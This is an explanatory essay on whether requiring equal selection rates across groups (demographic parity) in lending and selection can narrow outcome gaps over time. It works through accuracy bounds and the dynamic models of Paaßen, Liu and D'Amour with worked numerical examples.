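# Can enforcing independence on predictors reduce the link between group and outcome over time?

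## What independence means, what it costs in accuracy, and the argument from feedback

Independence, also called demographic parity or statistical parity, is a fairness criterion for rules that select people for opportunities such as loans, jobs and university places. A rule satisfies it when it selects the same share of every group. The criterion was influential in early research on discrimination by machine-learning systems. Researchers have argued over it since, mostly because it conflicts with accuracy when groups differ in the outcome the rule is meant to predict.

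A looser version of independence is older than that literature. The 1978 US guidelines on employee selection treated a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it was below four-fifths of the highest group's rate. *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity* (Hertweck, Heitz and Loi, 2021) reports that vendors of hiring algorithms have come to treat this rule of thumb as a hard constraint.

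Some researchers claim that enforcing independence would shrink the difference between the groups over time, although arguments about independence usually treat that difference as fixed. If deployed systems had to select at equal rates, more loans, jobs and places would go to the group that now gets fewer of them. The researchers expect that group's members to do better later as a result. The real correlation between group and outcome would then weaken, until an accurate rule would select at equal rates anyway.

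### A lending example

Suppose a bank has 100 loan applicants from group A and 100 from group B, and that 60 people in group A and 40 in group B would repay if they received loans. These shares, 60% and 40%, are the groups' base rates (or qualification rates), and the 20-point difference is the outcome gap. If the gap were zero, group and outcome would be independent, and an applicant's group alone would give the bank no information about repayment.

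The bank cannot know in advance who would repay, so it uses a predictor, a rule that guesses whether an applicant would repay based on information such as income, debts and payment history. The bank lends when the guess is favourable. Software usually learns such a rule from past cases, each with a label that records whether the borrower repaid or defaulted.

Labels can differ from true outcomes. Hertweck and colleagues borrow an example from the fairness researcher Reuben Binns, in which lenders allow men more delay in their repayments than women, so men and women who are equally good at repaying end up with different credit histories. Labels can be even less reliable when people assign them by judgement. *Are Parity-Based Notions of AI Fairness Desirable?* (Foulds and Pan, 2020) describes a program that St George's, a London medical school, developed around 1980 to screen applicants. The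 developers adjusted it until its scores correlated at more than 90% with those of the human selection panel. The program was very accurate when measured against its labels, but it reduced the chances of an interview for women and ethnic minorities, as the panel had done. Lending data also have a problem that researchers call selective labels. The bank sees outcomes only for the people it selected, so it never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

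The selection rate is the share of a group that gets a loan. The bank's unconstrained policy is the rule it would choose for profit or accuracy alone. With perfect foresight, that policy would be to lend to exactly the 60 good applicants in group A and the 40 in group B. Independence rules this out, because it requires

P(loan | group A) = P(loan | group B).

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed a different criterion, which compares only the people who would succeed:

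P(loan | group A, would repay) = P(loan | group B, would repay).

This is equality of opportunity. The bank with perfect foresight satisfies it, since everyone who would repay gets a loan. A bank that approves 45 of the 60 applicants in group A who would repay must approve 30 of the 40 in group B, and it may still approve more people from A than from B.

### What equal selection rates cost

Suppose now that the bank has to lend to the same share of both groups, and call that share *s*. If *s* is 50%, the bank must get at least ten people in group A wrong, because it has 50 loans for 60 people who would repay. It must also get at least ten wrong in group B, where it has 50 loans and only 40 people who would repay. In general, the error rate in a group can never be smaller than the distance between its selection rate and its base rate:

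error in A ≥ |0.60 − *s*| and error in B ≥ |0.40 − *s*|.

These two distances add up to at least 0.20 for any value of *s*, because 0.60 and 0.40 are 0.20 apart. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved more generally that if a predictor satisfies independence, the error rates of the two groups sum to at least the outcome gap.

| Common selection rate | Fewest errors in group A | Fewest errors in group B | Sum |
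|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 20 points | 0 points | 20 points |
| 50% | 10 points | 10 points | 20 points |
| 60% | 0 points | 20 points | 20 points |
| 70% | 10 points | 30 points | 40 points |

The bank can choose which group bears the errors. If it lends to 40% of each group, it refuses twenty people in group A who would have repaid, while at 60% it lends to twenty people in group B who will default. The two groups' error rates must add up to at least 20 points, so at least one group must have an error rate of 10 points or more. The theorem doesn't depend on group size, so overall accuracy can hide the problem. If group B made up only 5% of applicants and the bank lent to 60% of everyone, its overall error rate could be as low as 1%, with all the mistakes in group B.

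When the outcome gap is zero, the bound is also zero, and a perfect predictor automatically satisfies independence. The hope behind the feedback argument depends on this fact.

The bound is a floor under the errors, though, and a floor is not the same thing as a price. Real predictors make many mistakes before anyone constrains them. One that misjudges a quarter of each group already has error rates that sum to 50 points, far above the 20 that the theorem demands, and the theorem alone cannot tell us how much worse equal selection rates would make it. That depends on how many people sit close to the cut-off. Holden-Sim, Leech and Aitchison (2020), in *Legally grounded fairness objectives*, adjusted the cut-offs of a classifier that predicted reoffending among US defendants. The difference between racial groups in the rate of "high risk" predictions fell from 23.6 to 2.9 percentage points,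 and accuracy fell only from 67.0% to 65.7%, because the change mostly affected defendants about whom the classifier was unsure anyway. (Their method weighed several fairness criteria together, so this is not quite a price for independence alone.)

Profit can fall much more than accuracy, since a default usually costs a lender more than a good loan earns. In a case study of FICO scores, the standard US credit scores, Hardt and colleagues found that a lender held to independence kept 69.8% of the maximum profit, compared with 92.8% under equality of opportunity.

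When base rates differ, equal selection rates also leave the groups with different repayment rates among accepted applicants, refused applicants or both. If the bank accepts 50% of each group, all 50 borrowers in group A can be people who repay, but at most 40 of the 50 in group B can be. Holden-Sim and colleagues include a proof that some difference is unavoidable. If both groups had the same selection rate and the same repayment rates among accepted and refused applicants, the weighted average of those repayment rates, which is the base rate, would also be the same.

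Other fairness criteria also bring selection rates closer together, but by less than independence does. Equalised odds, which is stricter than equality of opportunity, requires equal acceptance rates across groups among those who would repay and also among those who would default. McNamara (2019), in *Equalized Odds Implies Partially Equalized Outcomes Under Realistic Assumptions*, showed that the difference in selection rates then equals the outcome gap multiplied by the difference between those two acceptance rates. If the bank accepts 80% of the people who would repay and 20% of those who would default, it selects 56% of group A and 44% of group B, leaving a gap of 12 points instead of the original 20. If there were no outcome gap, equalised odds would imply independence.

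### The dispute over independence

Hardt and colleagues see the conflict with accuracy as a reason to reject independence. They argue that a predictor that gets every applicant right can hardly be discriminatory, so a criterion that forbids it must be the wrong criterion. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) gives the extreme example of predicting physical strength, where a model that had to predict high strength equally often for men and women might be too inaccurate to be useful.

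Their other objection is that independence is too weak a requirement. The bank could choose borrowers carefully in group A and lend at random in group B, and it would still satisfy independence as long as it approved the same percentage of each group. This can happen unintentionally if the bank has little data on group B.

*Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) had already described deliberate versions. A firm might purposely select unqualified members of a group, wait for them to fail, and then cite the failures to justify future discrimination. The paper calls this a self-fulfilling prophecy. It also describes a milder form in hiring, where auditors count the interviews that minority candidates receive but check less carefully whether the firm invited the strongest ones. Ignorance can have a similar effect. If the most talented students in one group go into engineering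 and those in the other go into finance, an employer who recruits from finance will pick the wrong people from the first group even if it selects from both groups at equal rates. Equality between two groups also doesn't protect smaller groups within them.

These examples suggest that equal selection rates are not enough to establish fairness, though they may still be useful as one requirement among others. Dwork and colleagues propose what they call fair affirmative action, which requires equal rates between groups and similar treatment for similar people within each group. The second requirement stops a firm from picking the "wrong" members on purpose. One reason they mention for affirmative action is that current measurements miss potential that people could not develop because they lacked access to resources.

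Foulds and Pan answer the objection about the perfect predictor differently, by distinguishing the statistical task of predicting who will repay from the economic task of deciding who should get a loan. If unfair processes produced the differences in the data, a perfectly accurate classifier would perpetuate them, so Foulds and Pan consider the loss of accuracy intentional. Where an organisation will not accept a large loss of accuracy, they recommend a softer penalty on unequal rates. Even Hardt, in the blog post *approaching fairness* (2016), allowed that independence is not unreasonable for some applications, though he thought the case for it was subtle. In *Group Fairness* (2021), Räz re-examined the arguments of Hardt and Dwork and their respective co-authors and judged the case against independence "rather weak".

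Whether independence is justified could depend on what causes the gap between groups, and Hertweck and colleagues separate two sources. Measurement bias makes the records of people's abilities differ from their real abilities, as with the lenders who are lenient towards men. "Life's bias" makes the abilities people end up with differ from their potential at birth. In another of Binns's examples, women repay less often because more of them are single parents. A natural rule would be to enforce independence exactly when the groups have equal innate potential and either measurement bias or *unjust* life's bias has caused the gap between them.

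Hertweck and colleagues think the rule attractive and then give counterexamples in both directions. In the first, discrimination has left one group poor and living near polluting factories, so that more of its children develop a severe congenital disorder. A prenatal therapy prevents the disorder but causes recurrent migraines, and a perfect test identifies who needs it. The difference between the groups is plainly unjust, yet equal treatment rates could only withhold the therapy from someone who needs it or impose it on someone who doesn't. In the second, drones rescue people from a flood. They save most lives in the dense city, while one group lives mainly in the suburbs, through nothing worse than a mild preference for its own company. No injustice lies behind the difference, and still it seems wrong that the suburban group should have a tenth of the chance of rescue. (They concede that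 this second case is less robust than the first.)

The therapy case seems to me the more instructive for lending.

A loan, like the therapy, helps some recipients and harms others. Whether equal rates are right therefore depends on how the decisions affect people afterwards, as well as on the history of the gap.

### The argument from feedback

As McNamara summarizes it, one side of the dispute holds that an algorithm should predict the world as it is, and that changing the world is out of scope. But a lender changes the world whether it means to or not, because refusing a loan can affect whether the applicant is able to repay the next one. Prediction is called performative when deploying the model changes the distribution it predicts. If the decisions alter the people or the records from which later decisions are learned, they create a feedback loop.

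McNamara's answer to the "out of scope" view is that equalised predictions may help algorithms to avoid perpetuating structural inequality. The feedback argument goes further and has the inequality shrink. It runs as a chain:

equal selection rates → more opportunity for the disadvantaged group → better later outcomes → a smaller gap in new labels → a lower accuracy cost.

Formal models exist in which every step holds and the gap closes. Each step can also fail.

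Independence requires equal selection rates but doesn't set their level, so it need not bring group B any more opportunity. At a common rate of 50%, the bank makes ten more loans to group B than it would with perfect foresight and no constraint. At a common rate of 40%, it makes no additional loans to group B and complies entirely by lending to fewer people in group A.

More opportunity does not necessarily lead to better outcomes. In the lending example, if the bank has perfect foresight, the ten additional borrowers in group B will all default, and they may end up with debts and a worse credit record. The argument therefore needs a further assumption. The old predictor may have overlooked good applicants in group B, so that some of the new loans go to people who repay. A loan may do lasting good even to someone who defaults on it. Or people may prepare better once they see that they could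 get a loan, although the opposite could also happen, since an applicant who expects to be accepted at a lower standard has less reason to prepare.

Better outcomes in group B don't necessarily narrow the gap. If group B's base rate rises from 40% to 45% while group A's rises from 60% to 65%, the gap is still 20 points. Next year's applicants will also be mostly different people, and if their ability to repay depends mainly on schooling, health and family wealth, ten extra loans this year will hardly affect it. Selection can do almost nothing to change some gaps. For example, no hiring rule will make men and women equally strong on average.

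A real improvement may then fail to show up in the labels. If lenders keep recording late payments more strictly in group B, the recorded gap will persist after the true gap has narrowed. Conversely, a bank that forgives late payments in group B without recording them will show a smaller gap even though nobody's finances have changed.

A smaller gap in base rates does not guarantee that independence will cause only a small loss of accuracy. Zhao and Gordon's lower bound on error falls with the gap, but the loss for an imperfect predictor also depends on the information it has. Suppose both base rates have reached 50%, and the bank lends only to people whose estimated chance of repayment is above 70%. It has long credit histories for group A but little credit data for group B. Many applicants in A will exceed that threshold, but hardly any in B will, because their estimates all lie near 50%.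 Equal selection rates would therefore still cost the bank money, even though the base rates are equal. If the labels are biased, a predictor can also become less accurate against the labels while predicting the true outcomes better.

The same loop can also widen the gap, as in the self-fulfilling prophecy that Dwork and colleagues describe. A firm selects from each group at the same rate throughout, but it selects badly within the disadvantaged group. The people it selected from that group fail, their failures enter the records, and the next predictor is trained on data with a larger gap.

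### What would count as success

A smaller gap in the data could mean that more people in group B repay their loans, or only that the bank has changed whom it observes and how it records them. Both may bring the measured accuracy cost down. Only the former is a change in anyone's life, and for the claim that independence weakens the link between group and outcome, it is the one that counts. (Correcting biased labels is worth doing, but it reveals a smaller gap that was there already.)

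An equilibrium is a state that repeats itself under the current policy, and it is stable if small disturbances die out. A gap of zero may be a stable equilibrium under equal selection rates, but the gap may still reopen when the bank returns to its unconstrained policy. In that case the rule has to stay in force permanently, which is a weaker result than a change that lasts after the rule ends.

Base rates can also become equal at very different levels. If both end at 60%, twenty more people in every hundred in group B can repay a loan, and nobody in group A is worse off. If both end at 40%, group B is unchanged, and twenty fewer people in every hundred in group A can repay. The outcome gap and the bound on accuracy are zero in both cases.

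## A model in which equal selection rates close the gap

*Dynamic fairness* (Paaßen, Bunge and colleagues, 2019) presents the clearest formal case that equal selection rates can close the gap. It models two groups that compete for a limited number of places, and a classifier that never makes a mistake. Without any constraint, the classifier eventually gives every place to one group. If it has to select at equal rates, the groups converge, and the classifier eventually becomes perfectly accurate again.

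Everyone in the model has a score for their real ability to succeed, for example to repay a loan. Scores in each group follow an exponential distribution, so most people score low and a few score very high. If a group's mean score is μ, the share of its members above a cut-off θ is exp(−θ/μ).

There are *n* places, and the people who would succeed are the *n* highest scorers in the whole population. The accurate classifier therefore selects them by applying one cut-off to everyone. It satisfies equalised odds because it makes no errors in either group, and it needs no information about group membership. It fails only one of the common fairness criteria, independence.

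After each round the group means change:

new mean = (1 − α) × old mean + β × selection rate.

Here α is the fraction of their score that people lose each round, for instance because borrowers have living expenses, and β is what a positive decision adds to the score. Paaßen and colleagues illustrate the model with a protected group of 100 people, another group of 200, 50 places, α = 0.5 and β = 5.

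### How an accurate classifier excludes a group

If the two means are equal, the classifier selects one person in six from each group. Each mean then loses half its value and gains 5/6 per round, so it settles at 5/3, but this equilibrium is unstable.

Suppose the protected group's mean is 1.6 and the bigger group's is 1.7, which is 6% higher. The places go to people at the top of the distribution, where the bigger group's lead is larger. Its share above the cut-off is 17.3%, about 12% higher than the protected group's 15.5%. The bigger group therefore gains more, and its lead grows in the next round. Repeating the calculation gives the following averages.

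| Round | Mean, protected group | Mean, other group | Places for protected group | Places for other group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.60 | 1.70 | 15.5 | 34.5 |
| 3 | 1.54 | 1.73 | 14.3 | 35.7 |
| 5 | 1.41 | 1.79 | 12.1 | 37.9 |
| 7 | 1.17 | 1.92 | 7.8 | 42.2 |
| 9 | 0.72 | 2.14 | 1.5 | 48.5 |
| 10 | 0.43 | 2.28 | 0.1 | 49.9 |

The protected group's mean then decays to 0 and the other group's settles at 2.5. Every decision was correct, in that the people selected were the best 50 at the time. The mechanism doesn't depend on group size. If the smaller group had started slightly ahead, it would have ended with all 50 places and a mean of 5.

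Paaßen and colleagues show that the equal point is unstable when there are places for less than 1/e of the population, or about 37%. Near that point, a 1% lead in the mean produces a lead of ln(*m*/*n*)% in the selection rate, where *m* is the size of the population and *n* is the number of places. With 50 places for 300 people, that lead is 1.8%, and small gaps grow by about 40% a round. With 120 places, it would be 0.9%, and a small gap would slowly close even without a constraint. A large gap could still end in exclusion.

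The result also depends on how scores are distributed within each group. An appendix to the preprint extends the argument to bell-shaped (Gaussian) scores. Its derivation has a sign error, but the corrected version still supports the conclusion that the equal point is unstable if scores within each group are close together, which in the example means a standard deviation below about 2.5. With a wider spread, the groups overlap so much that the accurate classifier closes small gaps by itself.

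Accurate selection does not always produce the vicious circle. In *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies*, Pokharel, Sen and colleagues (2025) studied college admissions over generations and found the opposite. Their college always admits qualified applicants first, and attending it gives everyone the same high chance of being qualified in the next generation. In one of their examples, 10% of one group and 70% of the other are qualified at the start, there are places for 30% of the population, and both groups end with 27% qualified, without anyone enforcing equal rates. Unlike in Paaßen and colleagues' model, a group with 10% more qualified members gets at most 10% more places, so selection never magnifies its lead.

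### What equal selection rates change

Under independence, the institution takes the top sixth of each group. Both means then gain the same 5/6 per round, and the gain cancels when we subtract one equation from the other:

new difference = (1 − α) × old difference.

With α = 0.5, the difference halves every round. If the constraint begins when the protected group is already excluded, the difference falls from 2.5 to 1.25, then to 0.625, and continues towards zero, while both means approach 5/3. The derivation does not use the exponential distribution, so the convergence is more robust than the vicious circle.

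The loss of accuracy disappears along with the difference between the group means. In the first round, about 17 of the 50 people selected are not among the best 50. That number falls to 14 in the next round, then to 7 or 8, then 4, then 2. Once the means are equal, selecting the top sixth of each group also selects the top sixth of the population.

With α = 0, however, the difference in means never closes. Both groups gain 5/6 every round and stay exactly as far apart as they were. (With exponential scores the outcome gap would fade even so, because success depends on the ratio of the means, which approaches one as both grow. With bell curves of fixed width it would remain.)

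The total score at the end point is 500 under both exclusion (100 × 0 + 200 × 2.5) and equal rates (300 × 5/3). The institution gives out 50 gains of 5 points each round whoever receives them, so the constraint redistributes the score without adding to it. Under equal rates, the bigger group's mean is a third lower than under exclusion, and its base rate is 16.7% instead of 25%. The protected group's base rate rises from zero to 16.7%.

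The rule also has to stay in force. If it lapsed after seven rounds, when the difference would be down to 0.02, the equal point would become unstable again, and about fourteen rounds later the protected group would be getting less than one place. Whether such a policy can ever end depends on the model. Heidari and Kleinberg (2021), in *Allocating Opportunities in a Dynamic Model of Intergenerational Mobility*, found that the best policy favours disadvantaged applicants temporarily in some cases and permanently in others.

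### Which assumptions carry the result

Paaßen and colleagues say that the model is not necessarily realistic. They offer it as proof that equal selection rates can close the gap in some situations. It remains unclear how much of the model has to be true of a real lender or employer before equal rates would have the same effect.

The result depends mainly on two features of the update equation. Old advantages decay, and equal selection rates give both groups equal benefits. The second feature assumes that selection helps whoever receives it, that failure does no harm, and that both groups respond alike.

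If a place helps only the people who succeed, the results without the constraint stay the same, because everyone the classifier selects succeeds. Under equal rates, the protected group, with a mean of 1.6, fills between 16 and 17 places, but on average only 15.5 of those people are in the top 50 and benefit. All 33 or so from the other group benefit. The protected group gains less per person and falls further behind, and in the long run its mean goes to zero, as it does without the constraint. The other group's mean ends at 5/3 instead of 2.5, a third lower, even before counting any harm from failure.

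The ten extra borrowers in the lending example raised the same problem, which seems to be the weakest point of the hopeful case. Puranik, Guldogan and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Term Fairness in Sequential Multi-Agent Selection with Positive Reinforcement*, found a similar difficulty in a model of several universities that give some preference to minority applicants. If every admitted student encourages others to apply, the minority's share of the applicants reaches the universities' target, at least when both groups have the same distribution of scores. If only some of the admitted students serve as role models, universities that don't coordinate can cause the minority's share to fall.

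In the model from Williams and Kolter (2019), *Dynamic Modeling and Equilibria in Fair Decision Making*, equal selection rates bring two groups to the same average chance of repayment, even though defaults hurt a group more than repayments help it. This happens because refused applicants in both groups drift towards a common baseline, which quickly erases old differences. But Williams and Kolter prove that, apart from trivial cases, the groups never converge if the lender misjudges one more than the other.

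Jabbari and Wang (2026), in *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections*, also let failure lower a person's score. In their model, the gap between group means can vanish if the lender "invests" in people who are likely to improve, even when lending to them loses money at first. Independence doesn't require the lender to invest in this way.

For the gap to close, both groups must also respond to selection in the same way. If a place were worth 4 points to the protected group and 5 to the other, the difference would settle at 1/3 instead of zero. Groups can respond differently even if they have the same ability. Pokharel and colleagues added a small bonus for rejected members of whichever group is ahead, reasoning that people benefit from having successful friends and relatives. If a college turns 90% of its students into qualified adults and has places for 30% of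 the population, a bonus of 15 percentage points is enough to shut the other group out completely, and the groups end at 60% and 0% qualified. Applying equal selection rates to the same equations gives 37.5% and 27%, a much smaller but permanent gap. Bowles, Loury and Sethi (2014), in *Group Inequality*, likewise identified conditions under which segregated social networks keep groups unequal even without discrimination in the labour market.

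The speed at which the difference decays depends on α, and the value 0.5 is only an illustration. At α = 0.05 the difference would take between 13 and 14 rounds to halve, which is several centuries if a round is a generation. Wealth gives some idea of how slowly an advantage can fade. Derenoncourt, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Wealth of Two Nations*, estimate that white Americans had nearly 60 times as much wealth per head as Black Americans on the eve of the Civil War and have about 6 times as much today. They calculate that the ratio would still be 3 to 1 if both groups had saved at the same rate and earned the same capital gains since Emancipation. Wealth is not the same as the ability to repay a loan, but it affects that ability.

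Research funding offers a rough check on both decay and the benefits of selection, since panels also choose a few winners from a ranked list. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* (2025) cites a competition in which applicants just above the cut-off later accumulated more than twice as much funding as those just below it. But *Early-career setback and future career impact* found that the disadvantage faded among applicants to the US National Institutes of Health. Those who narrowly missed a grant received $0.29 million less from the agency over the next five years but no less in the five years after that, and they went on to perform better than the narrow winners. *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* (2026) found that early-career grants in the UK brought winners more research income later but no other measurable gain in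 academic output overall, though women who won gained citations and influence relative to women who didn't. These studies give clear evidence that selection helps people to be selected again, but much less evidence that it makes them better at the work, which is what β is supposed to represent.

The fixed number of successes matters less, because equal rates would close the difference in means with any number of places. With 100 places instead of 50, both means would end at 10/3. But if only 50 people can succeed, every additional success in the protected group means one fewer in the other group. Loans don't work this way, because one borrower's repayment doesn't stop another from repaying. Heidari and Kleinberg's model has no fixed total either. In their model, opportunities given to poorer families change the make-up of later generations, which can then make better use of further opportunities.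 Even a society that only wants to maximise its total payoff may therefore choose a poorer applicant over a richer one who performs slightly better.

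## Lending: how one round of loans changes credit scores

Paaßen and colleagues' model leaves out the harm a default can do to a borrower. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) included that harm in a model of a single round of lending in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*. They showed that equal selection rates can raise a disadvantaged group's average credit score, leave it unchanged, or lower it.

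### When a loan raises the borrower's score

In the model, people with higher credit scores are more likely to repay. A borrower who repays gains points, a borrower who defaults loses points, and a refused applicant's score stays the same. In their main experiment, Liu and colleagues set the gain at 75 points and the loss at 150. If *p* is the chance that a borrower repays, a loan changes the score on average by

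75*p* − 150(1 − *p*) = 225*p* − 150.

The expected change in score is zero when the chance of repaying, *p*, is 2/3, so a loan lowers the expected score of anyone less likely than that to repay. In general, the break-even chance is the loss from a default divided by the sum of that loss and the gain from a repayment, so it depends only on the ratio of loss to gain.

The bank has its own break-even point, which is *p* = 4/5 if a default costs it four times what a repaid loan earns. If a default costs ten times what a repaid loan earns, the break-even point is 10/11, or about 91%. Liu and colleagues assume that the bank's break-even point is higher than the borrower's, because a bank can lose the whole loan but earns only interest.

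The unconstrained policy therefore never lowers a group's average score, because everyone the bank accepts has a better than two-thirds chance of repaying. But the bank also turns away some people whom a loan would help. At a loss ratio of four, these are the applicants whose chance of repaying is between 67% and 80%. Equal selection rates raise a group's average score if the extra loans go to these applicants, but lower it if the loans extend too far to applicants whose chance is below 67%.

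### The outcome curve

Suppose the bank accepts a group's applicants in order from highest score to lowest. The group's average score rises until the next applicant has a two-thirds chance of repaying, and every loan after that lowers it. Liu and colleagues plot the change in average score against the selection rate and call the graph the outcome curve.

In this invented example, Group B, the disadvantaged group, consists of five equal-sized bands of applicants, whose chances of repaying are 90%, 75%, 60%, 40% and 20%.

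| Selection rate in group B | Chance of repaying in the last band accepted | Expected score change for each person in that band | Change in the group's average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | +52.5 | +10.5 |
| 40% | 75% | +18.75 | +14.25 |
| 60% | 60% | −15 | +11.25 |
| 80% | 40% | −60 | −0.75 |
| 100% | 20% | −105 | −21.75 |

Liu and colleagues call it improvement when a group's average score rises, stagnation when it stays the same, and decline or "active harm" when it falls. They also define relative harm, where the group does worse than it would have under the unconstrained policy, even if its average score rises.

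Here a bank with a break-even point of 80% would accept only the top band, and group B's average would rise by 10.5 points. Any selection rate between 20% and about 61% would raise it by more. Between 61% and 79% the average still rises, but by less than 10.5 points, which is relative harm. Above 79% the average falls.

### How the bank chooses the common rate

Independence requires the bank to select both groups at the same rate but lets it choose that rate, and it will choose the most profitable one. It raises the rate as long as the profit on the next borrowers in group A covers the loss on the next borrowers in group B. The rate therefore depends heavily on the sizes of the groups. If group B is small, its losses have little effect on total profit, and the bank sets a rate close to the one that would be most profitable for group A alone.

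Suppose that lending to group B at the rate the bank would freely choose for group A would lower group B's average score. Liu and colleagues prove that equal selection rates will then lower it too, provided that group B is a small enough part of the population.

Suppose group A also has five equal bands, with repayment chances of 98%, 96%, 94%, 90% and 60%, and a default costs the bank four times what a repaid loan earns. The table shows the most profitable choice under each rule and how that choice changes the two averages.

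| Rule | Group B's share of applicants | Selection rates, A and B | Change in A's average score | Change in B's average score | Change in the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | any | 80%, 20% | +50.1 | +10.5 | +39.6 |
| Equal selection rates | 18% | 80%, 80% | +50.1 | −0.75 | +50.85 |
| Equal selection rates | 30% | 60%, 60% | +39.6 | +11.25 | +28.35 |
| Equal selection rates | 50% | 40%, 40% | +27.3 | +14.25 | +13.05 |
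| Equality of opportunity | 18% | 73%, 60% | +46.3 | +11.25 | +35.1 |

Requiring equal selection rates harms group B when it makes up 18% of applicants, and gives it the best possible result when it makes up half. But the gap between the two groups' average scores grows in every row of the table. When the groups are equal in size, the gap grows by 26.55 points less under equal selection rates than under the unconstrained policy, and 22.8 of those points come from smaller gains in group A.

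Whatever the exact numbers, if group A's applicants are stronger than group B's at every rank, then at equal selection rates each borrower in A is at least as likely to repay as the borrower of the same rank in B. A's average score therefore gains at least as much as B's. In this model, equal selection rates can make the difference in scores grow more slowly but cannot shrink it. Unlike in Paaßen and colleagues' model, old advantages don't decay.

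Real credit scores have a maximum, however, so people near the top can gain few points. A wider gap in scores also need not mean a wider gap in outcomes, because someone who already has a 98% chance of repaying can become only slightly more likely to repay, no matter how many points they gain.

Equality of opportunity does better than equal selection rates for group B in this example because the bank lends to a smaller share of the group, 60%. Liu and colleagues prove that neither criterion is always safer. Equality of opportunity can even give group B fewer loans than the unconstrained policy would. This can happen if B contains a few very strong applicants and many weak ones, so that the unconstrained bank already lends to a larger share of the people who would repay in B than in A. Equal selection rates never reduce lending to B if the unconstrained bank selects a larger share of A than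 of B, because the most profitable common rate lies between the two rates it would otherwise choose.

### The experiment on FICO scores

Liu and colleagues then applied the model to the FICO data that Hardt and colleagues had used to compare profits. The data are a sample of 301,536 US credit scores from 2003, on a scale from 300 to 850. Liu and colleagues compared Black and white borrowers, set at 18% and 82% of the population. A person counted as a defaulter if they fell at least 90 days behind on at least one account in the following 18 to 24 months.

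The distribution of scores and the repayment rates come from real data. The data do not show how getting a loan changed anyone's score, so those changes are assumed. A repaid loan raises the borrower's score by 75 points, and a default lowers it by 150. The bank is also assumed to lose either four or ten times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan.

At a loss ratio of four, equal selection rates led the bank to lend to so many Black applicants that their average score fell. The unconstrained policy and equality of opportunity both kept the Black selection rate below the point where decline begins, and they had similar effects on the group's average score. At a loss ratio of ten, none of the three policies caused a decline. (Liu and colleagues mark the selection rates on graphs, where their position relative to the point of decline is what counts.)

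Requiring equal selection rates is safer with a more cautious bank, because such a bank leaves more useful loans unmade and also refuses to raise the common rate very far. In the invented example, an unconstrained bank with a loss ratio of ten would lend to 60% of group A and to nobody in group B, although a loan would help the top 40% of B. If group B makes up 18% of applicants, equal selection rates would lead the bank to lend to 40% of each group, which is the best rate for B.

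The assumed penalty for default matters just as much. If a default lowered a borrower's score by 75 points instead of 150, the borrower's break-even chance would be 50%. The 80% selection rate that harmed group B in the table would then raise its average score by 19.5 points, compared with 12 under the unconstrained policy. The FICO experiment shows that equal selection rates can overshoot with a realistic distribution of scores. It doesn't show how often this would happen, because that depends on the effects of lending, which Liu and colleagues had to assume.

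### Why underestimating a group changes the result

So far the bank has known everyone's chance of repaying. Liu and colleagues also consider a bank that systematically underestimates the scores of the disadvantaged group. They prove that this bank lends to fewer people in that group than one with accurate scores would, whether it follows the unconstrained policy or equalizes selection rates.

Suppose that in the example, with a loss ratio of four and group B at 18% of applicants, the bank underestimates each group B applicant's chance of repaying by 15 percentage points. The best applicants in B then appear to have a 75% chance of repaying, so the unconstrained bank lends to no one in B and the group's average score doesn't change. Under equal selection rates, the bank lends to 60% of each group, instead of the 80% it would choose with accurate estimates, and group B's average score rises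 by 11.25 points.

With accurate estimates, equal selection rates lowered group B's average credit score. Underestimation strengthens the case for equal rates because it makes the unconstrained policy worse for the group and keeps the constrained bank from lending too much. The range of selection rates that would be better for group B than the unconstrained policy widens from 20–61% to any rate up to 79%.

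Here the bank overlooks good applicants, as the feedback argument requires, but it still ranks the applicants within group B correctly. Without that ranking, the benefit would shrink or vanish.

A bank that knows enough about the effects of its loans can help a disadvantaged group more directly than by equalising selection rates. Liu and colleagues suggest maximising the group's average score, subject to a limit on lost profit. With accurate estimates and a loss ratio of four, the bank would lend to 40% of group B, whatever the group's size, provided that it accepted half its usual profit from the group.

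### What one round leaves out

In the model, a refusal does no harm. Liu and colleagues defend this assumption for credit scores on the grounds that a rejected application lowers a real score much less than a default does. But a refusal can do far more harm than lowering a score if it means someone can't repair a car or keep a business open. Liu and colleagues show how to add such harm to the model, and even a modest amount can change the ranking of the policies.

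If each refusal in the original example lowered the applicant's score by 20 points, the unconstrained policy would lower group B's average by 5.5 points, because it refuses 80% of the group. Equal selection rates at 80% would do slightly better, lowering the average by 4.75 points. Equality of opportunity would raise it by 3.25 points.

Refused applicants may also stop applying. Dankloff, in *Long term Effects of Fairness Metrics on Population Dynamics*, points out that most research on long-term fairness assumes participation stays constant, although applicants may give up on a lender they consider unfair. A bank could then approve the same share of remaining applicants from each group while the number of borrowers in one group shrinks.

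In the model, a change in credit score represents a change in the borrower's ability to repay, but a score is also a record. Some borrowers who default would have run into trouble even without the loan. Their scores fall even though the loan hasn't made them less able to repay. If that is common, the model overstates the harm from lending too much. But a low score can also harm borrowers, because other lenders act on it.

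Liu and colleagues deliberately modelled only one round because they thought that a designer usually knows when a system will come up for review, and that over longer periods the wider economy might matter more than selection. This is a reasonable defence of their model, but it also gives reason to doubt the feedback argument, which relies on selection to shape outcomes over many rounds.

### Many rounds of lending

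D'Amour, Srinivasan and colleagues extended the lending model to 100 steps in 2020 (results summarised in Srinivasan 2020, *ML-fairness-gym*). Two groups start with different distributions of credit scores, people can apply more than once, and each repayment or default changes the borrower's score. One simulated bank maximises profit, and another maximises profit while enforcing equality of opportunity at every step.

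The bank that enforced equality of opportunity sometimes used a lower cut-off for the disadvantaged group, and lent to more people who then defaulted. By the end, the groups were further apart than under the profit-maximising bank. Srinivasan measures this by each group's average chance of repaying, so the outcome gap itself widened. A plausible reason is that defaults push down the group's scores, including those of people who would repay. The bank then has to lower the cut-off again to reach the same share of them, which leads to more defaults.

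The disadvantaged group also received significantly more loans from that bank. Srinivasan notes that the group could count as better or worse off, depending on whether we judge welfare by loans or by credit scores. However, the constraint widened the outcome gap.

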